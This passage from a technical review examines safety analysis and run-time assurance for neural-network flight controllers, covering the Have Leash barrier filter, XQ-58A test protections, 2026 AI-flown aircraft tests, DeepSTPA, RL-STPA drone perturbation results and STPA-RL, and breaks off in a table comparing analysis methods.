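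The limits have to fit inside one another. The monitor's limits are narrower than the aircraft's real ones, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The filter must stay within the monitor's limits, or its avoidance turn could trip the monitor and end the test.

In the diagram, the pilot's request for control goes through the monitor, so a monitor fault could block both the automatic switch and the manual one. Hobbs and colleagues call for two to four redundant paths for the pilot's flight commands, but those commands have no effect until the selector switches to them. Hobbs and colleagues also require a faulty monitor to default to pilot control, but this works only if something detects the fault. A monitor that has frozen while sending "use the filter" may look healthy. A direct switch from the pilot to the selector would remove the problem.

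### How the filter chooses a command

Some run-time assurance systems replace the network's command with a prepared manoeuvre when danger is near. Hobbs and colleagues chose a filter because it changes the command as little as possible and so intervenes more smoothly. At each time step, it finds the command u that

minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i,

where u_des is the network's command, x is the state of the aircraft, and each BC_i is a barrier constraint. There is one for each limit, and it has the form

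BC_i(x, u) = ḣ_i + α(h_i).

Here h_i is the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. Its rate of change, ḣ_i, depends on the command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. The constraint therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

The following figures are illustrative. The wingman is directly behind the lead at a distance of d metres, the minimum separation is 50 m, and the wingman can set its closing speed c directly. The margin is h = d − 50, which shrinks at the rate c. If α(h) = 0.1h, with the gain of 0.1 measured per second, the constraint is

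−c + 0.1(d − 50) ≥ 0, which gives c ≤ 0.1(d − 50).

The filter caps the closing speed at 15 m/s at 200 m, 5 m/s at 100 m, and zero at 50 m. At 200 m, it reduces a network command of 25 m/s to 15 m/s but passes a command of 12 m/s unchanged. A wingman that always closes at the cap takes about 11 seconds to get from 200 m to 100 m, then another 23 seconds to reach 55 m.

The gain determines how late and how hard the filter brakes the wingman. To stay at the cap, a wingman closing at 15 m/s must slow down by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 m/s each second. Doubling the gain would allow a closing speed of 30 m/s at 200 m, but the wingman would then have to slow by 6 m/s each second. If it can slow by only 2 m/s each second, it cannot brake as hard as the filter requires.

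Since a real aircraft cannot change its closing speed instantly, engineers can include the braking distance in the margin:

h = d − 50 − c²/2a,

where a is the greatest deceleration relative to the lead. With a = 2 m/s², a wingman closing at 15 m/s from 100 m away has a margin of 100 − 50 − 56.25 = −6.25 m. It is still at twice the minimum separation, yet braking alone can't stop it from coming within 44 m of the lead. The filter can keep an aircraft inside the safe region but cannot help much if the aircraft starts outside it. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues require a check, before each test begins, that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the geofence. They also assume that the crew will change the geofence only while the safety pilot is flying.

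Engineers must also define "closest", because the filter compares changes in different units. They must decide how many degrees of roll count as much as one knot of speed. With a poor choice, the filter may command a violent roll when a small reduction in speed would also satisfy the constraints.

The constraints can also conflict. If the lead turns towards a wingman already beside the geofence, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints, and the filter must then alert the pilot. The planned flights would test collision avoidance and geofencing separately, then together. In some flights, a scripted controller would replace the network because a script can aim the wingman at the lead on demand, which a good network might rarely do. The lead can be a computer simulation, so the test doesn't have to endanger a second crew.

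### Unsafe control actions for the network, filter and monitor

Hobbs and colleagues went through the signals one by one. The main results for these three controllers are as follows.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Causes | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Provides a command that would break a separation, control, geofence or structural limit | Training that does not consider safety constraints | Penalise violations in training, use the filter during training, or both |
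| Network | Does not provide a command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value; notify the pilot |
| Network | Provides a command too early or too late | The network is out of step with the filter and airframe | Use a common clock |
| Filter | Provides a command that breaks one of those limits | Nine causes, described below | Checks on inputs and outputs; redundancy; supervision by the pilot |
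| Filter | Provides a command too late | The filter is out of step, or its calculation takes too long | Use a common clock; finish within part of the time step |
| Filter | Does not provide a safe command | The data drops out; no safe command exists; someone switches the filter back on after a limit has been broken | Alert the pilot; check the limits before switching on |
| Monitor | Switches to the pilot without need | Noise when the aircraft is close to a limit | Keep the network and filter within the limits despite noise |
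| Monitor | Does not switch, or switches too late | A fault in the monitor | Default to pilot control; notify the pilot |

The filter may send an unsafe command because:

- the aircraft is outside the conditions for which engineers designed the filter
- a position report is wrong
- the network's signal has stopped
- the network has never sent a signal
- someone has entered the wrong separation or geofence
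- the filter makes an error in its calculation
- the command is corrupted on its way to the selector
- the filter and the selector use different units, such as feet per second and knots
- the new path takes the wingman through the lead's jet wash

The filter has readable inputs, a formula and units, so an analyst can ask what would happen if each were wrong. The network has few parts that can be checked this way, so the table's single cause for its unsafe command does not show that it is the safer component. Even that cause is incomplete, because a network whose training did penalise violations could still give a dangerous command in a situation that the simulator never produced. This gap matters little to a team that relies on the filter to catch every bad command, but it would matter to one that counted causes to decide where to focus its effort.

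One requirement may also prevent another from taking effect. If the network's signal stops, the filter must use the last command it received or, if it received none, assume that the aircraft will continue its present manoeuvre. But a faulty network component must output a default value, which the filter would treat as a normal signal, so it might never use its fallback. The designers therefore need to choose one response or mark the default value as a fault. Repeating the last command can also be dangerous. If that command was a roll, the wingman may keep rolling until it approaches one of the filter's two limits, it reaches one of the monitor's limits, or the pilot intervenes.

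The monitor can also act too late even when it is working correctly. The aircraft keeps rolling until the safety pilot responds, so the margin between the monitor's limit and the aircraft's actual limit has to allow for that delay.

The safety pilot can take over too early as well as too late. An early takeover is safe but ends the test, and Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to the pilot not knowing the limits well enough. They therefore require a briefing on the limits before every test.

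### Soft constraints and added signals

The filter enforces only separation and the geofence, so the soft constraints depend on training and the safety pilot. These include staying behind the lead, flying no higher than it, avoiding its jet wash and flying smoothly. Smooth flight means that when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart, the wingman should avoid abrupt manoeuvres towards the lead and close at less than 10 feet per second. The formula for this constraint calculates the relative speed of the two aircraft but omits the limit, so an engineer would have to add one before using the formula in training.

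As with jet wash, the danger of losing sight of the lead aircraft depends on how long it lasts. A limit that doesn't specify a duration would be too strict for short violations or too lax for long ones.

Soft constraints can forbid commands that the filter allows. In the illustrative case, the filter would permit a closing speed of about 4 m/s at 300 feet (91 m), while the smooth-flight limit is about 3 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues ask how hard it would be to add the soft constraints to the filter. Adding them as absolute limits could make collisions harder to avoid. For example, if the wingman always had to stay below the lead, the filter could not avoid a collision by climbing. A better arrangement might let the filter break a soft constraint only when it has no other way to satisfy a hard one.

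The analysis also showed that six signals were missing from the design. Three carry information that the crew or later investigators need:

- the network's status or an explanation of its plan, for the pilot and test engineer
- the selector's state, including a warning if it stops receiving commands from the filter or the pilot
- the network's inputs and outputs, for the data recorder

Another signal sends the filter's inputs, outputs and state to the recorder. Investigators need both recordings to tell whether a bad command came from the network or from the filter's correction. The remaining two signals carry the crew's settings to the filter and to the network. Hobbs and colleagues call all six "feedback", but settings are control actions and can be unsafe themselves. If an engineer enters a separation of 50 feet instead of 50 metres, the filter will keep the wingman only 15 metres from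 the lead. The requirements include a check that such entries are reasonable.

### The XQ-58A before its first flight under learned agents

The 40th Flight Test Squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida was preparing an uncrewed aircraft for a test. Bowers and Thomas describe three STPA sessions. A four-day session combined training with an analysis of the aircraft without the AI, a five-day session added the AI, and a two-day session examined the AI in more detail. The test had three layers of protection.

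| Layer | Protections |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters clip each of the agent's commands to a fixed range; an automatic function disables the agent if speed or altitude limits are exceeded |
| Autonomy software | Training teaches the agent to stay within limits; the agent disables itself if they are exceeded |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so at set abort limits; the team knows what unsafe behaviour to expect |

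If "could do anything" is taken literally, the agent might also fail to disable itself, so the middle layer cannot be relied on and the other two have to be sufficient.

If the agent is disabled, another automatic function levels the wings, brings the nose to zero pitch, steadies the speed and gives control to the remote pilot. An autonomy operator, a test conductor and the pilot of a chase aircraft also take part in the test and coordinate by voice.

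One of the sessions' three main findings concerned the command limiters, which checked each command separately and without regard to earlier ones. Suppose the limits are 5 g and 60 degrees per second of roll. An airframe may withstand either but not both together, because rolling adds to the load on one wing. The limiters would also pass successive roll commands of 10, −20, 40 and −60 degrees per second, although the growing swings could lead to loss of control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

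The filter designed for Have Leash would be only a partial solution. It checks the combined effect of the commands, but only on separation and the geofence, so it could allow the same growing oscillation in an empty part of the range. The envelope protection monitor would be more likely to stop the oscillation because it can measure the roll rate and load factor.

The team also found that it could not easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the aircraft disabled the agent, so testing this function would have required flying to the real limits. With adjustable limits, the team could have set a false floor thousands of feet above the real one and checked that the aircraft disabled the agent there. Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable limits and involving testers earlier in design. However, someone could leave an adjustable limit at its test value or enter the wrong number.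 Have Leash's checks on the crew's settings address part of this danger.

The last finding was that the "autonomy mode" display did not reliably show whether the agent was in control. A remote pilot who wrongly thinks the agent is flying may wait for it to act, while one who does not realise it is flying could ignore an unsafe manoeuvre that needs the disable command. Bowers and Thomas asked for an unambiguous display of the agent's status.

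They concluded that the protections were "effective but imperfect" and that STPA had found new test hazards and gaps. This is the judgement of participants, who don't compare their results with those of the squadron's usual safety review. The flight lasted three hours, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory statement reported by TheBlaze. In the statement, an Air Force test official said that the mission had proved out a multi-layer safety framework. One successful flight is weak evidence that the framework works, because a flight tests a limit only if the agent comes close enough to trigger it.

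### AI-flown aircraft in late 2026

Since then, the US Air Force has expanded this kind of testing, with and without a pilot on board. In April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A, one of the two aircraft proposed for Have Leash, through 27 interceptions of a crewed T-38 in eight flights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* attributes the figures to Lockheed Martin and reports that the agent used live data from an infrared sensor. Army Recognition describes separate tests in which the agent flew the same aircraft through manoeuvres to evade a simulated missile while the safety crew stood ready to intervene.

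The Air Force has also converted several ordinary F-16s for such tests under its VENOM programme. They began flying in June 2026, and in July an AI agent flew one while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together. Its programme manager acknowledges that many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

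The newer Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jets without cockpits, designed to fly with crewed fighters. The two current types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both flew with outside companies' mission software in February 2026. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announces the YFQ-44A test. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) reports a four-hour mission in which a single operator on the ground controlled the YFQ-42A.

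In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight and left its software to work out the manoeuvres. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* adds that both manufacturers won production contracts in June and that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that, according to Shield AI, several collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) first flew in formation under its software on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range.

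The tests now include weapons. In July, a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert (U.S. Air Force, *Test phase*, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the General Atomics jet had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

These flights show that software can carry out demanding tasks in real aircraft, but not all of them are evidence about learned agents, because "autonomy software" may consist of written rules, trained networks or both. Networks also give commands at different levels. The XQ-58A's agent directly commanded acceleration, roll rate and throttle. On the US Navy's BQM-177A target drone, a layer of control laws turns high-level mission commands into flight control inputs (Naval Aviation News, 2025). If a network gave only the high-level commands, the layer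 below could reject an impossible turn before it became a control input, and analysts would have fewer commands to examine.

### What the limits leave uncovered

A filter can protect an aircraft only from dangers that appear in the data the filter receives. Suppose a position report places the lead 40 m farther away than it is. In the illustrative case, the filter would keep the reported distance above 50 m, but the true distance could shrink to 10 m. With an error of 60 m, the filter would allow the wingman to hit the lead at a closing speed of 1 m/s. In Have Leash, the network receives the same position reports as the filter, so nothing in its input would lead it to keep a greater distance.

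Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to check its inputs against their recent history and the aircraft's limits. This check would catch a sudden error, such as the lead aircraft appearing to jump 40 m in a tenth of a second, but perhaps not an error that grew by half a metre per second. The safety pilot can catch the slower error by looking out of the window, but an unmanned aircraft would need another independent source, such as a camera or radar that the network does not use. The same applies to an agent guided by an infrared sensor, like the one on the X-62A, if a filter relies on that sensor's track.

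The filter also uses a model of how the aircraft responds. If the model uses a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a heavier wingman can manage only 1.5 m/s², a wingman closing at 12 m/s will need 48 m to stop instead of 36 m. A filter that started braking at the last moment would let the wingman come within 38 m of the lead.

A recent accident shows that ordinary flight software can contain errors of this general kind. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off without injuring anyone. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was newly designed. Limits on an agent's commands would not prevent such an accident if the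 fault was in the autopilot that carried out those commands. Analysts who assume that the network could do anything should therefore also look for faults in the rest of the system.

Some hazards have no monitor. Jet wash is outside the scope of the Have Leash filter, which might steer the wingman into it to avoid the lead. Data loss, an unfinished mission and weapon release also need other safeguards. To find such gaps, an analyst can list the hazards and write beside each one what detects it, what acts on it, and whether either depends on the network. An entry that reads only "training" or "the safety pilot will notice" needs further work.

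A filter can keep an aircraft safe but still make it perform poorly by intervening too often. If the network keeps commanding a closing speed of 25 m/s while the filter allows only 15, the filter, not the network, controls the closing speed throughout the approach. If the wingman repeatedly approaches the monitor's limits, noise may also trigger handovers that end the test. Hobbs and colleagues therefore ask how much buffer the filter needs, and leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions.

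Frequent interventions also affect safety. Suppose the filter misses one unsafe command in a thousand. If the network gives one unsafe command per flight, the filter will let one through about every thousand flights. At a hundred per flight, it will let one through about every ten flights. Good training therefore still matters, even when the safety argument does not rely on it. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the misses as random. A wrongly entered separation could make the filter miss every command that depended on it.

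Removing the safety pilot is the largest change between these tests and operational use. In Have Leash, the selector gives the pilot control if the filter stops sending commands, and the monitor does the same if the aircraft exceeds its limits. A ground operator could take over only through a radio link. A fighter pilot directing the wingman from another aircraft would also have to fly their own aircraft, and might not be able to see the wingman.

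The unmanned version therefore needs an automatic fallback that is safe in each situation where the network or filter might fail. The XQ-58A's fallback levels the wings, which makes sense in open sky but could cause a collision in formation. If the lead is turning left and the wingman is on its left, levelling the wings takes the wingman straight ahead while the lead turns across its path. The fallback would first have to turn the wingman away from the lead, which requires the lead's position. If it takes that position from the faulty report that defeated the filter, it may turn the wrong way.

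## Extending the analysis to training and to the trained policy

Limits around a neural network can stop many of its dangerous commands, but they do not explain why the network produces them. To improve the network itself, engineers need to know which development decisions led to the bad behaviour and under which conditions the trained policy fails. DeepSTPA, published in 2023, extends STPA to the network's development. RL-STPA, published in April 2026, uses experiments to examine the trained policy.

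### What earlier studies left out

DeepSTPA grew out of a survey by Qi and colleagues, who searched titles and abstracts for papers on STPA and machine learning, found 144, and kept the 31 that combined the two subjects in their main method or case studies. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and only one study was about drones. All 31 derived safety requirements, four also produced test cases, and another four proposed changes to the system's architecture.

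Only two of the 31 papers included the development process in the control structure. None broke a component into smaller parts, so a neural network appeared as a single box. DeepSTPA addresses both omissions.

### Putting the developers in the diagram

Analysts using DeepSTPA follow the usual STPA steps but draw a larger control structure that includes the stages before operation: preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For reinforcement learning, preparation means building the simulated scenarios and writing the reward function. Analysts treat the developers as controllers, whose control actions include choosing the reward function, the network's architecture and the training algorithm's settings. The developers receive test results as feedback. Analysts also draw the layers inside the network and the information each layer passes to the next.

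In the banking aircraft example discussed earlier, the network learned to stop rolling too late because the simulator's response delay was too short. An ordinary control structure doesn't include anyone who sets that delay, so analysts have no command to examine. With the added stages, the diagram includes the developers, and analysts can write: "The simulator team provides a response delay of 0.2 seconds when the aircraft's delay is 0.5 seconds."

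They can then ask why this would happen. Perhaps the team took the figure from an early design and never received a measurement from the real aircraft. This could easily happen in a project like the XQ-58A, where separate programmes developed the aircraft and the agents. A suitable requirement is that the flight-test team must send the measured delay to the simulator team, which must retrain the network if the measurement differs from the original figure by more than an agreed amount. An auditor doesn't need to understand the network's parameters to check whether both teams have done this.

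### The braking example

Qi and colleagues demonstrate DeepSTPA on a car's automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network. For each possible action a in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking that action, and selects the action with the highest estimate. The analysis gives five unsafe control actions as examples.

| Where it arises | Unsafe control action |
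|---|---|
| Preparation | UCA-1: Incomplete reward function design |
| Training | UCA-2: Wrong setting of the training algorithm |
| Operation, whole component | UCA-3: The component does not provide the correct action signal |
| Operation, inside the network | UCA-4: A layer that picks out features examines its input too coarsely and extracts too little information |
| Operation, inside the network | UCA-5: The network's highest estimate differs from the true highest Q value |

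An analyst using ordinary STPA, which omits the development stages, would find UCA-3 but miss UCA-1 and UCA-2. In UCA-5, an error inside the network can lead to a missing command. For example, if braking is really worth 10 points and not braking is worth 8, but the network estimates 9 for braking and 11 for not braking, the car does not brake.

Most of these entries do not follow the rules for writing unsafe control actions. UCA-4 and UCA-5 are possible causes of UCA-3 and belong in the fourth step. UCA-1 has no context, so the developers cannot tell from it what is missing from the reward. A much more useful entry would be "The developers provide a reward function with no penalty for braking hard on a clear road."

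The remedies for UCA-5 are also general. They include more varied training data, replay of past experience, and extra rewards to guide the agent when rewards are rare. A team could adopt them all and still have a network that overestimates the value of not braking, because none specifies a test the network must pass.

Another remedy, balancing exploration and exploitation, suggests a hazard that the published example does not list. During training, an agent must sometimes try an action that looks inferior in case it turns out to be better. In the ε-greedy method, it chooses a random action with probability ε. Qi and colleagues describe the output layer as using this exploration policy to select its signal in operation too. If engineers left ε at 0.05 in a car that makes ten decisions a second, the car would choose a random action about once every two seconds. A requirement to set ε to zero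 before installation would be easy to test.

Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with another group's ordinary STPA of an emergency brake. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and STPA as partial. They assigned these ratings themselves. A diagram with more arrows will almost always produce more entries, and Qi and colleagues do not measure how many of the additional entries matter. They also rate DeepSTPA as costly and difficult, which seems fair.

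Adding the development stages is probably more valuable than drawing the network's layers separately. In a small flight-control network like the one described earlier, nobody can say what each layer is for, so separate layers give the analyst little to ask about.

### Work since 2023

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA in the same two directions for a self-driving car on motorways. Analysing the inside of the learned system works better here because it has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Engineers train the modules together, but each has a recognisable function and an interface with the others.

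The unsafe control actions include omitting tunnel entrances, where the light changes suddenly, from the simulated scenes, and favouring fast cruising over safe merging when optimising the model. Kou and colleagues also use monitors on the road to report problems to the developers. If the perception monitor finds a defect, for example, the engineers can change the training. They write that an analysis of operation alone would have missed most of their unsafe control actions. This is plausible, but they did not check it by having a second team analyse operation alone.

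Dividing development into stages is more complicated in reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The paper points out that the reward function influences which situations the agent explores, and therefore the data it learns from. For example, a drone penalized heavily for approaching trees may learn to stay away from them and get little practice in narrow gaps. Correcting the reward can therefore leave too little data on some situations, so analysts need to re-examine both together.

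*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposes another framework for such safety cases and demonstrates it on three applications in small uncrewed aircraft. The guidelines in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) keep STPA's four steps for machine-learning systems but cover harms beyond the usual safety losses.

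Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that existing standards are insufficient for systems developed from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore preparing guidance on "learning assurance", the work needed to show with enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

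Under this guidance, developers must define an operational design domain for the learned component, which is the set of conditions in which it has to work as expected. The domain includes the range and distribution of each parameter, and developers use it to check whether their data are complete and representative. They must also define what the component does when it receives data from outside the domain. An analysis like DeepSTPA can help identify parameters that belong in the domain, such as the aircraft's response delay, but developers need experiments to find the range in which a particular policy works.

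### Phases of flight in place of a control structure

RL-STPA provides a procedure for such experiments. In the second step of STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure. Analysts can identify the phases from the order of events, from expert knowledge, or by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar. Engineers train the agent on the whole mission and then test it on each phase separately.

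For each phase, analysts list unsafe control actions under the usual four types. They then look for causes with perturbation tests, in which the trained policy flies in simulation under progressively worse conditions. The proposed perturbations include sensor noise, a sensor with up to half its field of view blocked, delayed inputs, slow or noisy motors, fog, moving obstacles, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour (about 18 m/s). The results lead to limits on where the agent may operate and to changes in its reward or training. Engineers retrain the agent and repeat the cycle until it meets the safety criteria.

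Analysts who replace the control structure with a list of phases leave out the remote pilot and the pilot's display. A list of phases would therefore not have revealed the missing indication of the agent's status that Bowers and Thomas found on the XQ-58A. It makes more sense to use the control structure to show the controllers around the agent, and the phases to organise the tests of the agent itself.

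The phases may also be incomplete, because Senczyszyn and colleagues derive them from successful missions. A drone that abandons a landing or diverts around a closed area goes through phases that a successful flight may not include. Testing the phases separately can miss problems at the transitions, such as a drone starting its descent while still swinging around a tree.

### A drone in a forest

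The demonstration uses a simulated quadcopter, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers a package in a forest. The quadcopter must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and deliver within 0.5 m of the target. The study's three hazards are violating the minimum separation (H-1), failing to reach the destination (H-2), and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre (H-3).

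Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the agent for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), after 50 trials to choose the settings. PPO uses one network to choose actions and another to predict the reward, and it restricts how far a single update can change the policy. In its usual form, the algorithm maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A)],

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A measures how much better than expected the action was, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. The study sets c to 0.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent more likely in one update.

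Another setting is the discount factor γ, which is 0.99. A penalty 100 steps ahead therefore counts for about 37 percent of its value (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1 percent. If the simulator ran at 50 steps a second, the agent would have little reason to act on a collision ten seconds away. An analyst should examine settings like this under DeepSTPA's UCA-2.

The mission has three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach a target the same distance beyond it. The analysis gives one unsafe control action of each type.

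| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The agent does not avoid a critical obstacle as it approaches [H-1] |
| Provided | UCA-2: The agent makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle [H-3] |
| Wrong timing | UCA-3: The agent does not start avoiding the obstacle early enough [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The agent does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance [H-1] |

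UCA-4 concerns magnitude, not duration. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures in a 9 m/s wind to it, but report that the agent's avoidance was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. None of the four entries in the table covers avoiding a real obstacle too strongly. The analysts should add this unsafe control action, since a drone that swerves too far from one tree may hit another.

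The success rates fell as the wind increased. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe 20 runs for the trajectories they examined, and the success rate at each wind level probably comes from 20 runs as well. The last two columns below are based on that assumption.

| Wind | Reported success | Successful runs out of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 20 | 84–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 | 84–100% |
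| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 | 76–99% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 11 | 34–74% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 8 | 22–61% |

### Is the drone safe up to 4.5 m/s?

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula,

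[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. They show how little 20 runs can establish. A perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of only 84 percent, and 19 successes with 76 percent. The results clearly separate calm air from a wind of 9 m/s, but they do not show whether the agent is worse at 4.5 m/s than in calm air.

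Even a true success rate of 95 percent would be poor in a forest. If the drone has to pass ten trees and each pass is independent, it gets past all of them only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand passes, the team would need about 3,000 passes without a failure. That is a lot of flying for a real drone but feasible in many simulators.

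A more basic problem is what the study counts as a success. With a single tree and no wind, the drone completed every run but violated the 0.25 m minimum separation. Senczyszyn and colleagues say the violation did not lead to a loss scenario. But the study defines such a violation as hazard H-1, and it breaks the first system-level constraint, so the agent failed its safety requirement even in the easiest conditions.

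The team's slides from September 2025 differ from the later paper on this point. In them, Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline test. They also report the 55 percent success rate for "heavy wind", whereas in the paper that rate is for medium wind and the rate for heavy wind is 40 percent. An engineer who wanted to rely on the study would have to ask the team which account is right.

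The paper's evaluation formula is a better way to report separation. It gives a penalty of −5(d_min − d)/d_min, where d is the measured distance and d_min is the required distance of 0.25 m. The penalty is −1 at 0.20 m and −5 at contact. The formula should apply only below 0.25 m, because it would give a bonus at larger distances. The worst penalty in each run would show whether the drone missed the requirement by a centimetre or almost hit the tree.

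The proposed limits also exclude much of the mission. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent, and the drone violated the minimum separation several times. A real forest has clusters, trees of different sizes and wind, often all at once. Limiting the drone to obstacles of one size would probably keep it out of the forest altogether.

The team then planned to add 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves the results to future work. According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 percent. If each figure comes from 20 runs, the improvement is probably real. But the success rate does not show whether the drone kept its distance from obstacles or became worse at something else. After retraining, the team would have to repeat all the tests, including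 those the old version passed.

### What perturbation tests can and cannot establish

With enough runs and the right measure of success, perturbation tests can support an operating limit. For example, a team might state with 95 percent confidence that, in its simulator, the drone stays at least 0.25 m from a single tree in at least 99.9 percent of passes when the wind is below 4 m/s. That would give a wind-speed range for the operational design domain, although the developers would still have to specify how often each wind speed occurs.

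The limit also needs an enforcer, which could be the remote pilot or a run-time assurance function, and the control structure should include this role. If the drone's wind estimate can be 2 m/s too low, the drone has to turn back when the estimate reaches 2 m/s to stay within a true limit of 4 m/s.

The tests can also link conditions to failures. Because the testers set the wind, they can attribute a difference between otherwise identical runs to it, but they can't tell what went wrong inside the network. The agent may never have learned to correct for drift, or it may react to the tree too late. The drone itself may also be the problem. If the 15 m/s speed limit is an airspeed, no policy could make the drone advance against an 18 m/s headwind. Testing a conventional controller in the same wind would help separate the limits of the aircraft from those of the network.

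The tests also cannot show that the team has found every loss scenario, as Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge. Seven perturbations with five levels each have 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take more than 1.5 million simulated flights for a single arrangement of trees. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the critical regions, which saves time but may miss a failure in a region that nobody thought critical.

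All these results also depend on the simulator. For example, wind swirls behind a tree, and a simulator that applies the same steady wind everywhere would not reproduce this. Engineers can repeat some of the simulated conditions with a real drone, at first with soft obstacles, and compare its distances from the obstacles with those in the simulation. If the real drone comes much closer, the simulated operating limit is not valid. A close match in a few conditions would be encouraging, but would not validate the simulator for other conditions.

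### STPA-RL is a different method

*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to find loss scenarios. The system under analysis need not contain a learned controller. The paper's example is a set of railway platform doors that open when a train stops. The model has four door positions, three train states, and an obstacle that is either present or absent. With two commands, "open" and "close", this gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of state and command.

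The agent receives a reward for each safe command, and an unsafe command leads to a hazard and ends the episode. After training, Chang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes and recorded the sequences that ended in a hazard. They derived 38 loss scenarios from 4 hazards and 11 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the train becomes ready to depart just as the doors finish opening, and the controller commands "open" again instead of "close". Failing to close the doors before departure was the most common hazard, at 38 percent of the total.

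That percentage describes the simulation, not real platform doors, because it depends on the transitions the programmers chose and on the mistakes the trained agent still made. The scenarios also show which events preceded a hazard, but not why a real controller would give the wrong command, which analysts want to know in the fourth step. There are only 48 combinations, so a computer could check them all.

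A search of this kind could be more useful for a trained drone policy, which can face far too many situations to check them all. Chang and colleagues reward their agent for safe commands, so the better it learns, the fewer hazards it finds. To test a drone, engineers could instead reward a second agent for finding combinations of wind and trees in which the drone comes too close to an obstacle. Senczyszyn and colleagues similarly suggest that future work replace the fixed grid of perturbations with a method that concentrates on high-risk regions. Such a search might find failures between grid points, though it could not prove that none remained.

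## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

STPA, like simulated flights, can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Anyone deciding whether to accept an analysis needs to know how much STPA usually finds, how much work it takes, and what a careless analysis looks like. Several published comparisons help with this, although people with a stake in STPA ran some of them.

### An experiment with students

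In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart compared STPA with fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to derive safety requirements for the software. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find.

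| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
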